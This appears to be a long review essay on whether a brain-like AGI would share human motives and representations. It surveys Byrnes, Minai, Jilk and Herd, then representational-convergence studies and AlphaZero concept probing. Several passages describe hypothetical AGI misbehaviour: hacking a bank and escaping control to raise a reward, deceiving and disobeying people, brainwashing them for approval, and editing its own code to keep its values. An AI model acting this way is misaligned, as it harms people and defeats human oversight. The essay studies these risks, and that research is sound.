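*Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (Jilk, Herd and colleagues, 2017) argues that what psychologists know about people is evidence about an AGI that imitates the essential computations of human cognition. AI safety researchers often warn against treating a machine as though it had human thoughts and feelings, but the paper argues that this warning does not apply to such an AGI. The argument depends on the machine working the way human cognition does, so it would not cover a machine that matches humans only in ability.

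They also suggest that human intelligence may depend on human drives. A drive is an inborn tendency to find certain things rewarding or unpleasant, such as food when hungry or the company of other people. Babies seek company before they can speak, and they learn to speak through it. If a brain-like AGI needs social drives to develop intelligence, any highly intelligent one would have them, and they might help make it friendly.

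Many human drives also subside for a while once satisfied, as hunger does after a meal. A machine with similar drives might be less likely to pursue one goal at the expense of everything else. This would depend on which drives engineers copied, since some people never feel they have enough money or status.

### Teaching values in stages

Minai expects any AGI to need drives and lifelong learning, and wants it to learn values as children do. Companies now train a language model on a huge amount of text and only afterwards teach it to behave acceptably. Minai compares this to civilising an adult raised by wolves, and expects harmful tendencies to survive beneath superficially good behaviour. He would instead teach ethics from the start, matching the lessons to what the machine can do at each stage. Owners house-train a puppy before its choices become complicated, and a child who learns to avoid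 tantrums is likely to become a more responsible adult. Minai hopes that an AGI taught this way would find it intolerable to violate its values.

Minai does not expect a human-like AGI to behave perfectly. A robot attendant in a nursing home would need autonomy, creativity and imagination, because it would be useless if it had to ask permission for everything. But those traits would also let it deceive and disobey people. Minai therefore aims for "bounded alignment", which he names after bounded rationality, the idea that people settle for decisions that are good enough. An agent has bounded alignment if its behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, which is roughly what people expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

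Experiments on early learning give this plan only mixed support. The speech recognisers that switched languages kept traces of their first language, but the text models lost almost all of theirs unless training in it continued. Early lessons in kindness might fade too. Minai accepts that an agent's values could fail under stress or bad influence, as people's do. He also wants an AGI to have inborn traits that make it easier to teach, but leaves open what they should be, a question Byrnes considers the central problem.

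### A part that learns and a part that rewards

Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026), he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain learns from scratch, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and he calls these parts the Learning Subsystem. Until they learn something during the person's life, they are no more useful than chance, like an empty memory stick or a neural network with random connections. They are not blank slates, though, because they have inborn learning rules and wiring.

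*Two subsystems* describes the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, as the Steering Subsystem. It works from birth and has many specific reactions built in. A mouse, for example, runs away when a dark shape grows larger overhead, because the shape may be a bird. Evolution could not have attached this reaction to particular neurons in the cortex, because what those neurons represent depends on what each mouse learns. The Steering Subsystem therefore has its own simpler form of vision.

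It also sends rewards to the Learning Subsystem. To simplify, people and squirrels may learn in similar ways, but people find high status rewarding and squirrels find burying nuts rewarding, so they learn to do very different things. In the same way, a single program can become good at chess or Go, depending on what its engineers reward.

This account resembles Cannell's view of the brain as a universal learning machine. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, calls Byrnes's work a remarkable synthesis. Its writer had suggested in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain. But the evidence is incomplete. Some researchers believe that the cortex hardly controls newborns' movements, which fits Byrnes's theory. Experiments on babies are hard to interpret, however, because a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn.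 Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues.

Byrnes expects Josh Tenenbaum and the psychologist Steven Pinker to reject his theory, because they think evolution built more specialised abilities into the cortex. If they are right, copying the cortex might bring some human motives with it.

*New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) gives several reasons to think that even a desire for justice comes ultimately from the Steering Subsystem. One is that MuZero, a program that learns to play games from rewards, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero, and would never start fighting for justice. Another is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting. The first example shows that this kind of learner needs some reward,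 but not that the reward must be social. The second is direct evidence about social behaviour, though a mouse caring for its young is very different from a person caring about justice.

### Whether intelligence needs kindness

Engineers who copied only the Learning Subsystem would have to supply the rewards themselves. Byrnes thinks any AGI will probably need curiosity, and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to people and their speech. Without that tendency, a curious machine might study the shapes of clouds forever. An AGI might need these drives only early in training because, once experienced, it would look for information whenever it was useful.

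Byrnes counts sympathy and guilt, like hunger and the fear of spiders, among the human drives that intelligence does not require. Jilk and colleagues suggest that at least some social drives are necessary for intelligence. Byrnes's main counterexample is high-functioning sociopaths, including a couple of people he has known well. They understand science, language and other people, and can carry out elaborate plans. They can also say what would be honourable in a given situation, but they do not care about doing it. Byrnes adds that people with autism or schizophrenia also have general intelligence, although their social drives differ from other people's and from each other's.

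These examples show that an intelligent adult can lack ordinary sympathy, but not that intelligence can develop without any social drive. Byrnes himself says that sociopaths are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. Sociopaths also grow up among people with ordinary instincts, who look after them and teach them to speak. Jilk and colleagues may therefore be right that a brain-like AGI has to take an interest in people. But that interest need not be friendly, as con artists show.

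Byrnes expects the first brain-like AGIs to lack sympathy unless someone makes a special effort to build it in. Nobody knows exactly how the brain produces sympathy, and engineers can build a capable machine without finding out. They can also invent rewards that no animal has, such as a reward for increasing a bank balance. Such a reward would be easy to program and would work well at first. A more competent machine might then discover that it could borrow money or hack the bank, and that it would earn more if nobody could control it.

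Jeff Hawkins, who also divides the brain into two parts, is much less worried. As Byrnes summarises him, a copy of the cortex would have no goals and would be as harmless as a map on a table. Byrnes agrees that the cortex alone has no goals, but argues that it would therefore do nothing useful. Anyone building an AGI will have to add a source of goals, and the danger depends on what they add.

### The exception of language models

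Language models are a possible counterexample to Byrnes's expectation. They have no hypothalamus, yet they usually follow instructions sensibly and behave considerately. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a fictional optimist cites both humans and language models as evidence against Byrnes.

Byrnes answers that language models get most of their abilities by imitating human writing, whereas a brain-like AGI would get its abilities by learning what leads to rewards. People imitate others when they want to, for instance because they admire them, but a language model in its first stage of training copies what people do without needing any such wish. Byrnes thinks this makes the models safer but also leaves them unable to work things out far beyond what people already know.

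A reader of the essay replied that companies increasingly train these models with rewards as well, and that the models might keep human-like goals from the imitation they started with. The mathematical proofs of October 2026 count against Byrnes's claim about ability, since some contain constructions no person had thought of, but they are weak evidence about motives. If training with rewards helped produce the new abilities, it may also have weakened the habits learned from imitation.

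This exception complicates the argument from shared constraints. Language models learn less like people than a brain-like AGI would, but they may act more like kind people because they have copied that behaviour directly. Making a machine learn more like a person could therefore give it less human motives.

### Why a good upbringing might not be enough

Children respond to kindness partly because of instincts they were born with. If an AGI without those instincts were raised in a loving family, as people who hear about these problems often suggest, it might learn a great deal about the family without coming to love them. In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes points out that people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees this way, sometimes with terrible injuries as a result. Jilk and colleagues would first work out how human social instincts operate, then build them into the machine, and only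 then raise it among people. Byrnes agrees with them about the first step and finds their paper generally reasonable.

He is less sure how long the effects of an upbringing would last. Parents can influence children who live with them, but adults who have spent years in a distant city often adopt different habits and beliefs. An AGI that kept learning might likewise come to do whatever its rewards and the real world made worthwhile. This is a problem for Minai's plan, because teaching in stages controls only the first part of the machine's experience.

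Byrnes still thinks childhood can matter. People from different cultures have different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect can do great harm. An AGI might also act on its early values before it had time to outgrow them, or change its own code to preserve them. Careful teaching could then matter a great deal, as long as the AGI had instincts that made it respond.

A caring upbringing might also be too slow to compete. The machine would have to talk with people at human speed, however fast it could think, so a company that skipped the conversations would finish much sooner. Byrnes suggests replacing most of the conversations with sped-up videos of people, labeled to show who deserves admiration. He doesn't know whether this would work.

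### Copying the instincts as well

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes four human social instincts that he considers especially important. People enjoy seeing their friends happy and being liked and admired by them. They also enjoy provoking their enemies and seeing them suffer. If engineers did learn to copy human social instincts, Byrnes would leave out the two hostile ones.

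Even friendly motives could go wrong in a powerful machine. A machine that wanted only to make people feel good might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Byrnes thinks the wish for approval helps restrain humans from such acts, because it leads them to respect other people's preferences and take pride in following social norms. But a machine that wanted approval might get it by brainwashing people into admiring it.

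Deciding who should receive sympathy is also difficult. Humans feel more sympathy for some than for others, and their sympathy can change when their friends start caring about a new group. A machine with a slightly different version of the instinct might care about people as little as people care about bacteria. It might also spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

Byrnes uses his own honesty to examine whether good behaviour would survive a large difference in power. When he feels tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. A machine clever enough never to be caught might have no reason to feel that way. But he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind, and he is willing to annoy people by disagreeing with them when he is confident that he is right. He concludes that he takes pride in honesty itself, and that such pride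 could survive in a very powerful machine if engineers designed its motives correctly, though he has only a rough idea of how they would do it.

Herd, who wrote the 2017 paper with three co-authors, says in *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (2025) that he still endorses much of its logic but not its rather optimistic conclusions. He only partly agreed with those conclusions at the time, as a compromise with his co-authors, so his view has changed less than it might seem.

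Herd gives two reasons for doubt. An AGI probably won't have human social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. And even if it had them, people behave well partly because of the society they live in, which an AGI would not share in the same way. When a reader blamed slavery and the genocide of Native Americans on false beliefs instead of psychopathy, Herd replied that both played a part, along with self-interest. Ordinary people can persuade themselves that the victims are not fully human, or go along with atrocities out of fear for their own families. If human instincts can fail this badly among humans, copying them well would not be enough to make an AGI safe.

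### Whether intelligence pulls motives away

A more speculative argument, from *human intelligence may be alignment-limited* (bhauth, 2023), is that becoming more intelligent may itself change what a mind wants. Building on an earlier post by the same writer that described children as minds that improve themselves, bhauth hypothesises that a longer childhood allows more self-improvement but also lets people's motives drift further from the goals evolution favoured, such as having children. Under this hypothesis, human intelligence stopped increasing when the harm from further drift outweighed the benefit of extra ability.

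For example, suppose a longer childhood made adults 5% more capable, but also reduced the share of their effort that went into raising children by 6%. Their overall success by evolution's standard would be

1.05 × 0.94 ≈ 0.99

of what it was before, so evolution would not favour the change.

bhauth reaches this hypothesis by elimination. The alternative considered is that high intelligence requires genes with unusually few harmful mutations. bhauth rejects this because very intelligent people have such varied minds, and some people cannot picture objects or remember faces. But different mutations could affect different abilities, so this variety does not rule the alternative out. Other costs could also have limited childhood, such as the energy and years of care that Gopnik describes.

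bhauth suggests that people may have an inborn mechanism that lengthens childhood when they are safe and have plenty of food. The hypothesis predicts that places with these conditions would have somewhat more intelligent adults, but also lower birth rates and more people with obsessive hobbies. Some countries seem to fit this description, though bhauth does not claim that the hypothesis explains them.

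Low birth rates are a poor test because birth rates can fall without any change in motives. Contraception lets people satisfy their evolved desire for sex without having children. The prediction about food also seems wrong for physical growth. Byrnes lists slower growth and lower fertility among the brain's built-in responses to hunger, and well-fed children generally reach puberty earlier, not later. Young people in rich countries do depend on their parents for longer, but schools and job markets can explain that. A better test would compare people in the same society, with similar schooling and access to contraception, to see whether those whose minds matured more slowly cared less about having children.

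Even if the hypothesis is true of people, machines would not face the same limit on drift. Evolution limits drift in people because those who do not want children leave fewer descendants. A company that rewards ability has no similar reason to limit drift, at least until the drift harms its business. The hypothesis would then suggest that the most capable machines tend to have the motives least like people's, which is the opposite of what step 5 requires.

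bhauth also considers whether drift might stop an AI near the human level by making it lose interest in improving itself, but notes that many people keep that interest. Nor does intelligence have an obvious connection with kindness. Byrnes contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, who seems to have been a good person, with the physicist William Shockley, whom he strongly dislikes. He would hesitate to apply even a clear pattern among humans to a machine far more intelligent than any of them.

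### A human temperament with inhuman powers

Human-like learning and drives could still make a machine easier to predict. Minai notes that people understand why a bird flies away from them because they also run from danger. An AGI with familiar drives might be understandable in the same way. Jilk's essay *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself* calls this a "devil you know" strategy. People have raised children for thousands of years, so they know more about how a human-like mind develops than about how an alien one would. Jilk accepts that nobody could know what goals the machine would eventually choose, just as parents cannot know what their children will want as adults.

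This advantage depends on how closely the AGI resembles humans. Byrnes argues that if an AGI were within the human range in every respect, researchers could predict its behaviour by observing people. But it would probably not grow up with a human body in a human community, its instincts would be an imperfect copy, and it might have ten times as many artificial neurons as a brain has real ones. To work out the effect of each difference, researchers would need a detailed theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce moral feelings, which does not exist yet.

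The human range also includes dangerous people. Herd thinks comparisons between AI and humans are useful partly because the public already knows that people can be deceptive, unpredictable and sometimes very dangerous. One reader of Jilk's essay imagined an AGI with a nearly human mind and paranoid delusions that produced conspiracy theories millions of times faster than any person. The same reader pointed out that a team of people can stop one member who tries to seize power. That protection depends on nobody being much stronger or faster than everyone else.

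Byrnes expects that if there were many AGIs, competition would create pressure to replace generous ones with more ruthless ones. Designers who gave a machine the best human instincts might therefore lose to a company that left them out.

Copying also makes a low rate of unacceptable behaviour more serious. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and 99.99% of them are acceptable, it makes one unacceptable decision every ten days, which would be quite good for a person. A million copies would make 100,000 unacceptable decisions a day. The copies would also have the same weaknesses, so an event that provoked one of them to do something terrible might provoke them all at once.

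## Whether more capable systems come to represent the world as people do

A machine might come to represent the world much as people do without human instincts or a human childhood. Every learner faces the same world, where dogs have more in common with wolves than with teapots. If learning well means discovering such facts, good learners may end up with similar representations wherever they start. That would limit how far their representations diverge, and step 5 would be partly true whether or not steps 1 to 4 are.

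### How to compare two systems

Researchers compare how a brain and a network arrange the same items, because the parts of the two systems do not correspond one to one. They present the same pictures or words to both and record the pattern of activity that each item produces. Within each system, the more the patterns for two items differ, the farther apart those items are.

Suppose two systems see a dog, a wolf and a teapot, with these distances:

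| Pair | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 2 | 7 |
| Dog and teapot | 8 | 8 |
| Wolf and teapot | 9 | 12 |

The two systems agree completely on nearest neighbours. In both, the dog and the wolf are each other's nearest neighbours, and the teapot's nearest neighbour is the dog. Both systems also put the three distances in the same order. But in system A the teapot is four times as far from the dog as the wolf is, while in system B it is only slightly further. The correlation between the two columns is therefore only 0.75, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

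Studies with many items use similar measures. Neighbour overlap is

(1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

where n is the number of items, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the sets of k items nearest to item i in the two systems. It ignores how far away the neighbours are. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes every pair of items into account:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Here Kᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼ measure how similar items i and j are in each system, relative to the average. CKA is 1 when the two tables of similarities are proportional. Brain researchers often instead predict the activity of brain cells from the activity of a network, fitting the prediction on some pictures and testing it on others.

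### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Much of the early work on such comparisons covered only vision, Quanta Magazine reports. The current debate began when Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared vision models with language models by giving photographs to the vision models and the photographs' captions to the language models. The larger the models were, the more similarly the two kinds arranged their representations, although one had learned from images and the other from text. The researchers proposed that models are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", and named the idea after Plato, who believed in an ideal reality behind appearances.

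Their explanation is that a photograph and a caption are two views of the same events. Suppose a learner works out how much more often each pair of events occurs together than chance would predict. If each view preserves everything about the events, the learner will get the same table of numbers from either one. Real captions leave out most of what is in a photograph, so the argument describes an ideal case. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models become more alike but objects to the Platonic conclusion. It argues that representations cannot converge on a table of statistics, because the table is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the agreement may come from accidental correlations.

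The argument about AGI requires only that models and people share a statistical picture, whether or not an ideal reality exists. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes this condition testable. If brains are also approaching that picture, whatever makes models more like each other should also make them more like brains.

### Comparisons with human brains

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, made this comparison with 594 vision models and 36 language models. Four people had looked at thousands of photographs in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. The researchers gave the photographs to the vision models and their captions to the language models, then used CKA to compare the models with the brains. Models that did better on standard tests were more similar to the brain, with a correlation of 0.89 for language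 models and 0.53 for vision models. These correlations measure how closely similarity followed performance, so even 0.89 would be possible if the best model resembled a brain only slightly.

The researchers also followed some models through training and found that similarity to the brain rose before performance did. In the language models, it levelled off after about a tenth of the training, when scores on two tests were only about half their eventual maximum. Shen and colleagues suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards greater ability. That would give step 2 some support, but the order alone does not show that the step is necessary. Similarity may rise early because networks tend to learn broad distinctions first, as Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts, and brain scans may detect those distinctions best. In the middle layers of the language models, similarity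 to the brain later fell somewhat while performance continued to improve.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, found a similar pattern among vision models. Models that recognised objects better were more like each other and predicted human brain activity better. In some visual areas, the typical model reached about 60% of the best score possible given the noise in the recordings. The better models also had a lower local dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways an item differs from its closest neighbours. Larger models and more training data lowered it further. The lower dimension may explain why good models resemble each other, since a simpler arrangement leaves less room for differences, but the study shows only that these properties occur together.

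Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, asked 20 people and five language models to rate 766 words from stories told in Mandarin. The ratings covered ten aspects of meaning, such as space, time, causality and emotion. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, larger models gave ratings more like people's on eight of the ten. On the other two, emotion and animacy (how far a word suggests a living thing), the models' ratings correlated with people's but did not reliably get closer as the models grew. With only five models, whose sizes were partly guesses, the study could easily have missed a small improvement.

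Ratings are answers to questions, so they are weaker evidence about a model's internal representations. However, Hong and colleagues also recorded the brain activity of a storyteller and 22 listeners, and tested how well each set of ratings explained the activity shared by speaker and listener. The larger models' ratings came closer to the results from human ratings, but large differences remained for animacy, emotion and how social a word is. A machine that has read about grief without losing anyone might well differ from people especially on these aspects. These aspects also affect whom people care about, so a machine could share most human concepts and still differ in the ones that matter most for how it treats people.

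### Vision that passes the human level

The strongest evidence against steady convergence comes from monkeys, whose visual systems are much like ours. For years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted the activity of monkeys' brain cells better. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) found that this was no longer true. The study tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys, taken in a brain region that helps identify objects. The most accurate networks predicted this activity less well than some less accurate ones did.

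*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended this to hundreds of networks and three datasets. In one dataset, networks predicted the cells' activity better as their accuracy rose to about 70% on ImageNet, a standard test of naming objects in photographs. Networks at that level explained about half of the variation in the cells' activity, and more accurate networks explained less. In another dataset, EVA-02, a 2023 network that recognises objects better than people do, predicted the activity of the monkeys' cells no better than a 2019 network did.

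The third set of data suggests why. In an online game, people marked the parts of a photograph they considered important for recognising the object. The researchers compared these marks with the parts that most affected each network's answer. The match worsened as networks approached and passed human accuracy, because the networks relied more on background textures and other features that people mostly ignore. Some even used watermarks, which may help a network name the objects in a particular collection of photographs but reveal nothing about the objects themselves. So the best networks may be diverging from people partly because they have learned shortcuts that work on the test.

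This divergence is avoidable. When the researchers also trained networks to use the parts that people had marked, the networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' cells better, and the 2023 study reports that such training need not reduce accuracy. A highly accurate network can therefore see more as people do, but the usual training does not reward this. The same would be true of a self-improving AGI unless someone, or the AGI itself, made similarity to people one of its goals.

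### Similarity that comes from size

Two models can appear similar without having learned anything in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA, a measure of similarity between models' representations, gives a positive score even to random data when a model's layers have many units compared with the number of test items. Larger models have wider layers, so their scores can rise even when their representations of the world are no more alike. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. The more pairs they compare, the better the best match will be by chance.

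Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, so that a photograph of a dog might go with a caption about a bridge. Let s be the real score and τ a score that shuffled items exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A real score of 0.6 becomes 0.5 if τ is 0.2, but only 0.2 if τ is 0.5.

They then repeated the comparison of vision and language models with 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned photographs. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Chance has little effect on neighbour overlap, since two models of any size would share only about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours by luck. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close together but not on the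 whole arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

The comparisons with brains may have a similar problem. Shen and colleagues also used CKA, and better language models are usually larger, so size could account for part of their trend. But the bias shrinks as the number of photographs grows, and they had thousands.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models with untrained copies of themselves, whose connections were still random, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The untrained models were more similar to each other than the trained ones were, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612, and their neighbour overlap was also higher. Since the untrained models had learned nothing about the world, their similarity must come from their common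 design and from the problems themselves. A high score on these measures therefore does not show that two models have learned the same thing.

Even when the trained models represented a problem similarly, they processed it differently. CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a model's eventual success or failure became detectable, but 0.274 in the later layers. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most of them got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that models that succeed at arithmetic have to work alike because there are few correct ways to do it, while there are many ways to reach the answer to a common-sense question. If they are right, how far an AGI's thinking could diverge from ours would depend on the subject.

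### The replies of September and October 2026

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap compares only nearby items and ignores distances, while CKA compares all the items and depends on distances. To separate these differences, the paper uses the spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In the earlier example, both systems have the same tree, with one link from the dog to the wolf and another from the dog to the teapot. The tree covers all the items, as CKA does, but two trees can match even if their links differ in length.

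After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would explain, and larger models generally shared more. The scores fell steeply when the links' lengths also had to match. When a 10% difference in length reduced a shared link's credit to 39%, the average score dropped to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. A stricter rule reduced both to about 6%. You et al. concluded that models converge on which items belong together, both nearby and across the whole arrangement, but much less on how far apart the items are.

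In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, questioned both results. They found that about 88% of the links that two trees shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats what neighbour overlap already measures. They also traced the lost CKA trend to calibrating the best match among all layers. In one family of models, this changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead chose a layer in advance, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families. In another family, changing a routine choice about how to prepare the data reversed the trends in both CKA and neighbour overlap. Whether whole arrangements converge is therefore still open.

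Shi and colleagues also examined a result from *Back into Plato's Cave*, another 2026 study, which found that neighbour overlap between vision and language models collapses in larger collections of photographs. In their own test, the typical overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 9.1% with 256 photographs to 0.85% with 16,384. This is at least partly because a larger collection makes the test harder. The ten photographs nearest to a spaniel may include cats and horses in the small collection but only spaniels in the large one, where a caption that mentions only "a dog" is too vague to show which are closest. The overlap expected by chance fell even more steeply, from 3.9% to 0.06%, so the measured overlap went from about twice the chance level to about 14 times.

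### How all of this can be true

These percentages show that representations can be converging and still be far apart. Even in the small collection, a typical vision model and a typical language model shared fewer than one in ten of their nearest neighbours. Similarity rises with ability, but that trend does not show how similar the models will eventually become.

The results also depend on what counts as the same arrangement. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters specify this. If any stretching is allowed, agreement can be nearly automatic. Any triangle can be stretched into any other, so any two systems that represent a dog, a wolf and a teapot as the corners of a triangle would match. But if all distances have to be equal, hardly any two models could match. Shi and colleagues proved that,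 in a simple mathematical model, two learners with different training goals can come to agree on the order of all distances without agreeing on the distances themselves. Most of the disagreement they examined in real vision and language models, however, did not fit this pattern.

Training could make models less alike at first and more alike later. Usama and Chang compared untrained models with trained ones, while Huh and colleagues compared weaker trained models with stronger ones. Untrained models may resemble each other because none of them has learned anything. Weaker trained models may each make their own mistakes, and stronger ones may be more alike because they have learned some of the same facts.

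The disagreement about vision is harder to resolve. Shen and colleagues report that similarity to the brain keeps rising as accuracy nears its maximum, while Linsley and colleagues report that it falls, although both took their vision models from the same public library. The recordings may explain some of the difference. Each point in an fMRI scan combines the activity of many neurons, whereas the electrodes used in monkeys picked up much smaller groups. A network could become more like a brain in its broad categories while using increasingly different details to tell objects apart. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by applying one measure to both kinds of recording across all these models.

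AI systems could converge on an accurate representation of the world without converging on the human one. Human vision is only one approximation of what is there, shaped by what our ancestors needed to notice. As a system became more accurate, its similarity to people might therefore rise and then fall. Linsley and colleagues found roughly this pattern, although reliance on shortcuts such as watermarks would produce the same curve. To put a limit on divergence, a defender of step 5 would have to show both that there is a final representation and that the human one is close to it.

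### What human text can prove

Most of the evidence for convergence comes from models that learned from people. Writers decide which things deserve names and which differences are worth mentioning, and a model that learns to predict their sentences learns many of those decisions too. If such a model resembles a human brain, it may be because both reflect human culture, rather than because there is only one good way to describe the world. This could also explain why similarity to the brain tracked performance more closely in language models than in vision models. Shen and colleagues instead suggest that language requires more abstraction, which leaves fewer good solutions. Their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because every language model they tested had learned from human writing.

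Vision models are only a little more independent of people than language models are. People took the photographs, usually of things that interested them, and centered those things in the frame. People also chose the categories in ImageNet, which include many dog breeds. If a vision model and a language model both represent two breeds as similar, both may have learned the similarity from people.

Shen and colleagues compare convergence to the evolution of eyes. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved camera-like eyes because both needed to form an image from light. The example is persuasive because neither animal learned from the other. A comparable test for AI would use a system trained on little or no human data, such as AlphaZero, which researchers have searched for human chess concepts. Models that predict the results of an action, as a robot might, could provide another test if they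 learned from their own experience. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) has begun to study such models, and notes that earlier work mostly compared vision and language.

A self-improving AGI might begin with human text and then learn more and more from its own experiments. It might also come to observe things that people cannot perceive directly, such as radio signals or computer network traffic. The argument of Huh and colleagues applies to learners with different views of the same events, so it gives no reason to expect that a person and a machine would form similar pictures of events that only the machine had observed.

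## What systems keep when they learn from their own activity

Step 4 of the argument from shared constraints is that self-improvement starts from a human-like system and preserves its constraints. Nobody has built an AGI that learns as people do, so nobody can watch one improve itself. But several systems have become much better by learning from their own activity, and researchers have studied how much they have in common with people.

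### A player that taught itself

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without seeing a human game, and came to play all three better than any person. A neural network estimates who will win from a given position and which moves are promising, and a search program uses these estimates to explore future moves. The network's connections are random at first, so its estimates are useless. But AlphaZero plays against itself, running 800 simulations before each move, and the search tends to find slightly better moves than the network would choose alone. The network then learns to predict the search's choices and the results of the games, which makes the next search better. Self-play changes the network's connections, but engineers fixed its design and its way of learning in advance.

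Even AlphaGo, which started by learning from human games, was not confined to human ideas. Its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol surprised Lee and the commentators.

McGrath and colleagues wanted to know whether AlphaZero had nevertheless arrived at human ideas about chess. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, treated a concept as any rule that gives a position a number. The rule for the "bishop pair", for instance, gives 1 if a player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took many concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program in which people had written rules for scoring things like threats and the safety of the king, and added 116 of their own. Then they trained simple formulas, called probes, to predict each concept from the activity in one layer of AlphaZero's network. For concepts with a range of values, they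 scored a probe by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the concept's true value in a position, g is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

They repeated this for all 20 layers at many points in a million-step training run. Many concepts started to become readable around step 32,000, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. By step 64,000, a probe of the tenth layer could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75. Other probes could detect whether a player could capture the opponent's queen or was about to be checkmated. A second training run produced very similar results.

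AlphaZero learned chess in a partly familiar order. Early in training, the number and value of the pieces explained most of its estimate of who would win, while mobility and king safety became important only later. However, its preferred openings changed during training in a different way from those of top human players over the years.

Some human concepts, especially ones about pawns, could never be read from AlphaZero's network, though this may be a fault of the probes. Others became readable and then less so. For example, Stockfish's score for an imbalance of pieces became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe for Stockfish's overall score favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. The two programs represent the same position differently partly because they search differently.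 Stockfish's search always follows an exchange of pieces to the end, so its scoring rules can ignore a capture like this, but AlphaZero's network has to take it into account.

A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies a concept, and its success does not show that the network uses what the probe detects. The probing results are still good evidence that some human chess concepts are useful to any strong player, because AlphaZero had no human games to copy them from. Sharing these concepts did not give AlphaZero human limits. It considers far more positions than a person could and needed no human teacher.

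### Ideas that human games lack

AlphaZero also seems to have ideas that people did not have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for them by treating a concept as a direction, v, in the network's internal activity. For each concept, they searched for the v that minimised

‖v‖₁

the total size of its entries, while still meeting the conditions that defined the concept. This favours simple patterns that involve few parts of the network. Because a chess plan unfolds over several moves, they used AlphaZero's search as well as its network to find concepts that explained sequences of moves.

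The researchers then discarded most of the concepts they had found. To count as new, a concept had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games. It also had to be teachable, so they checked whether another program that did not know the concept could learn it from examples and use it. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles, which they gave to four of the world's top grandmasters.

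In one puzzle, most players would capture a pawn or piece with a rook and continue attacking on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to the edge to regroup its pieces on the other side. After studying AlphaZero's moves in example positions, all four grandmasters became better at finding the moves it would choose. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn which ideas suit which positions and then rarely try other pairings, while AlphaZero formed its own pairings.

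The researchers conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge goes beyond what people know but not beyond what people can grasp, which is consistent with the idea of universality. But they removed any concept that was hard to teach, so the grandmasters never saw the ideas they were most likely to struggle to understand. The grandmasters were also among the best players alive, and the study measured success by their agreement with AlphaZero, which a player might reach by imitating a style without fully understanding it.

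For step 4, the more important finding is that such concepts exist at all. People have studied chess for centuries, yet a system that learned from its own games developed concepts they had not.

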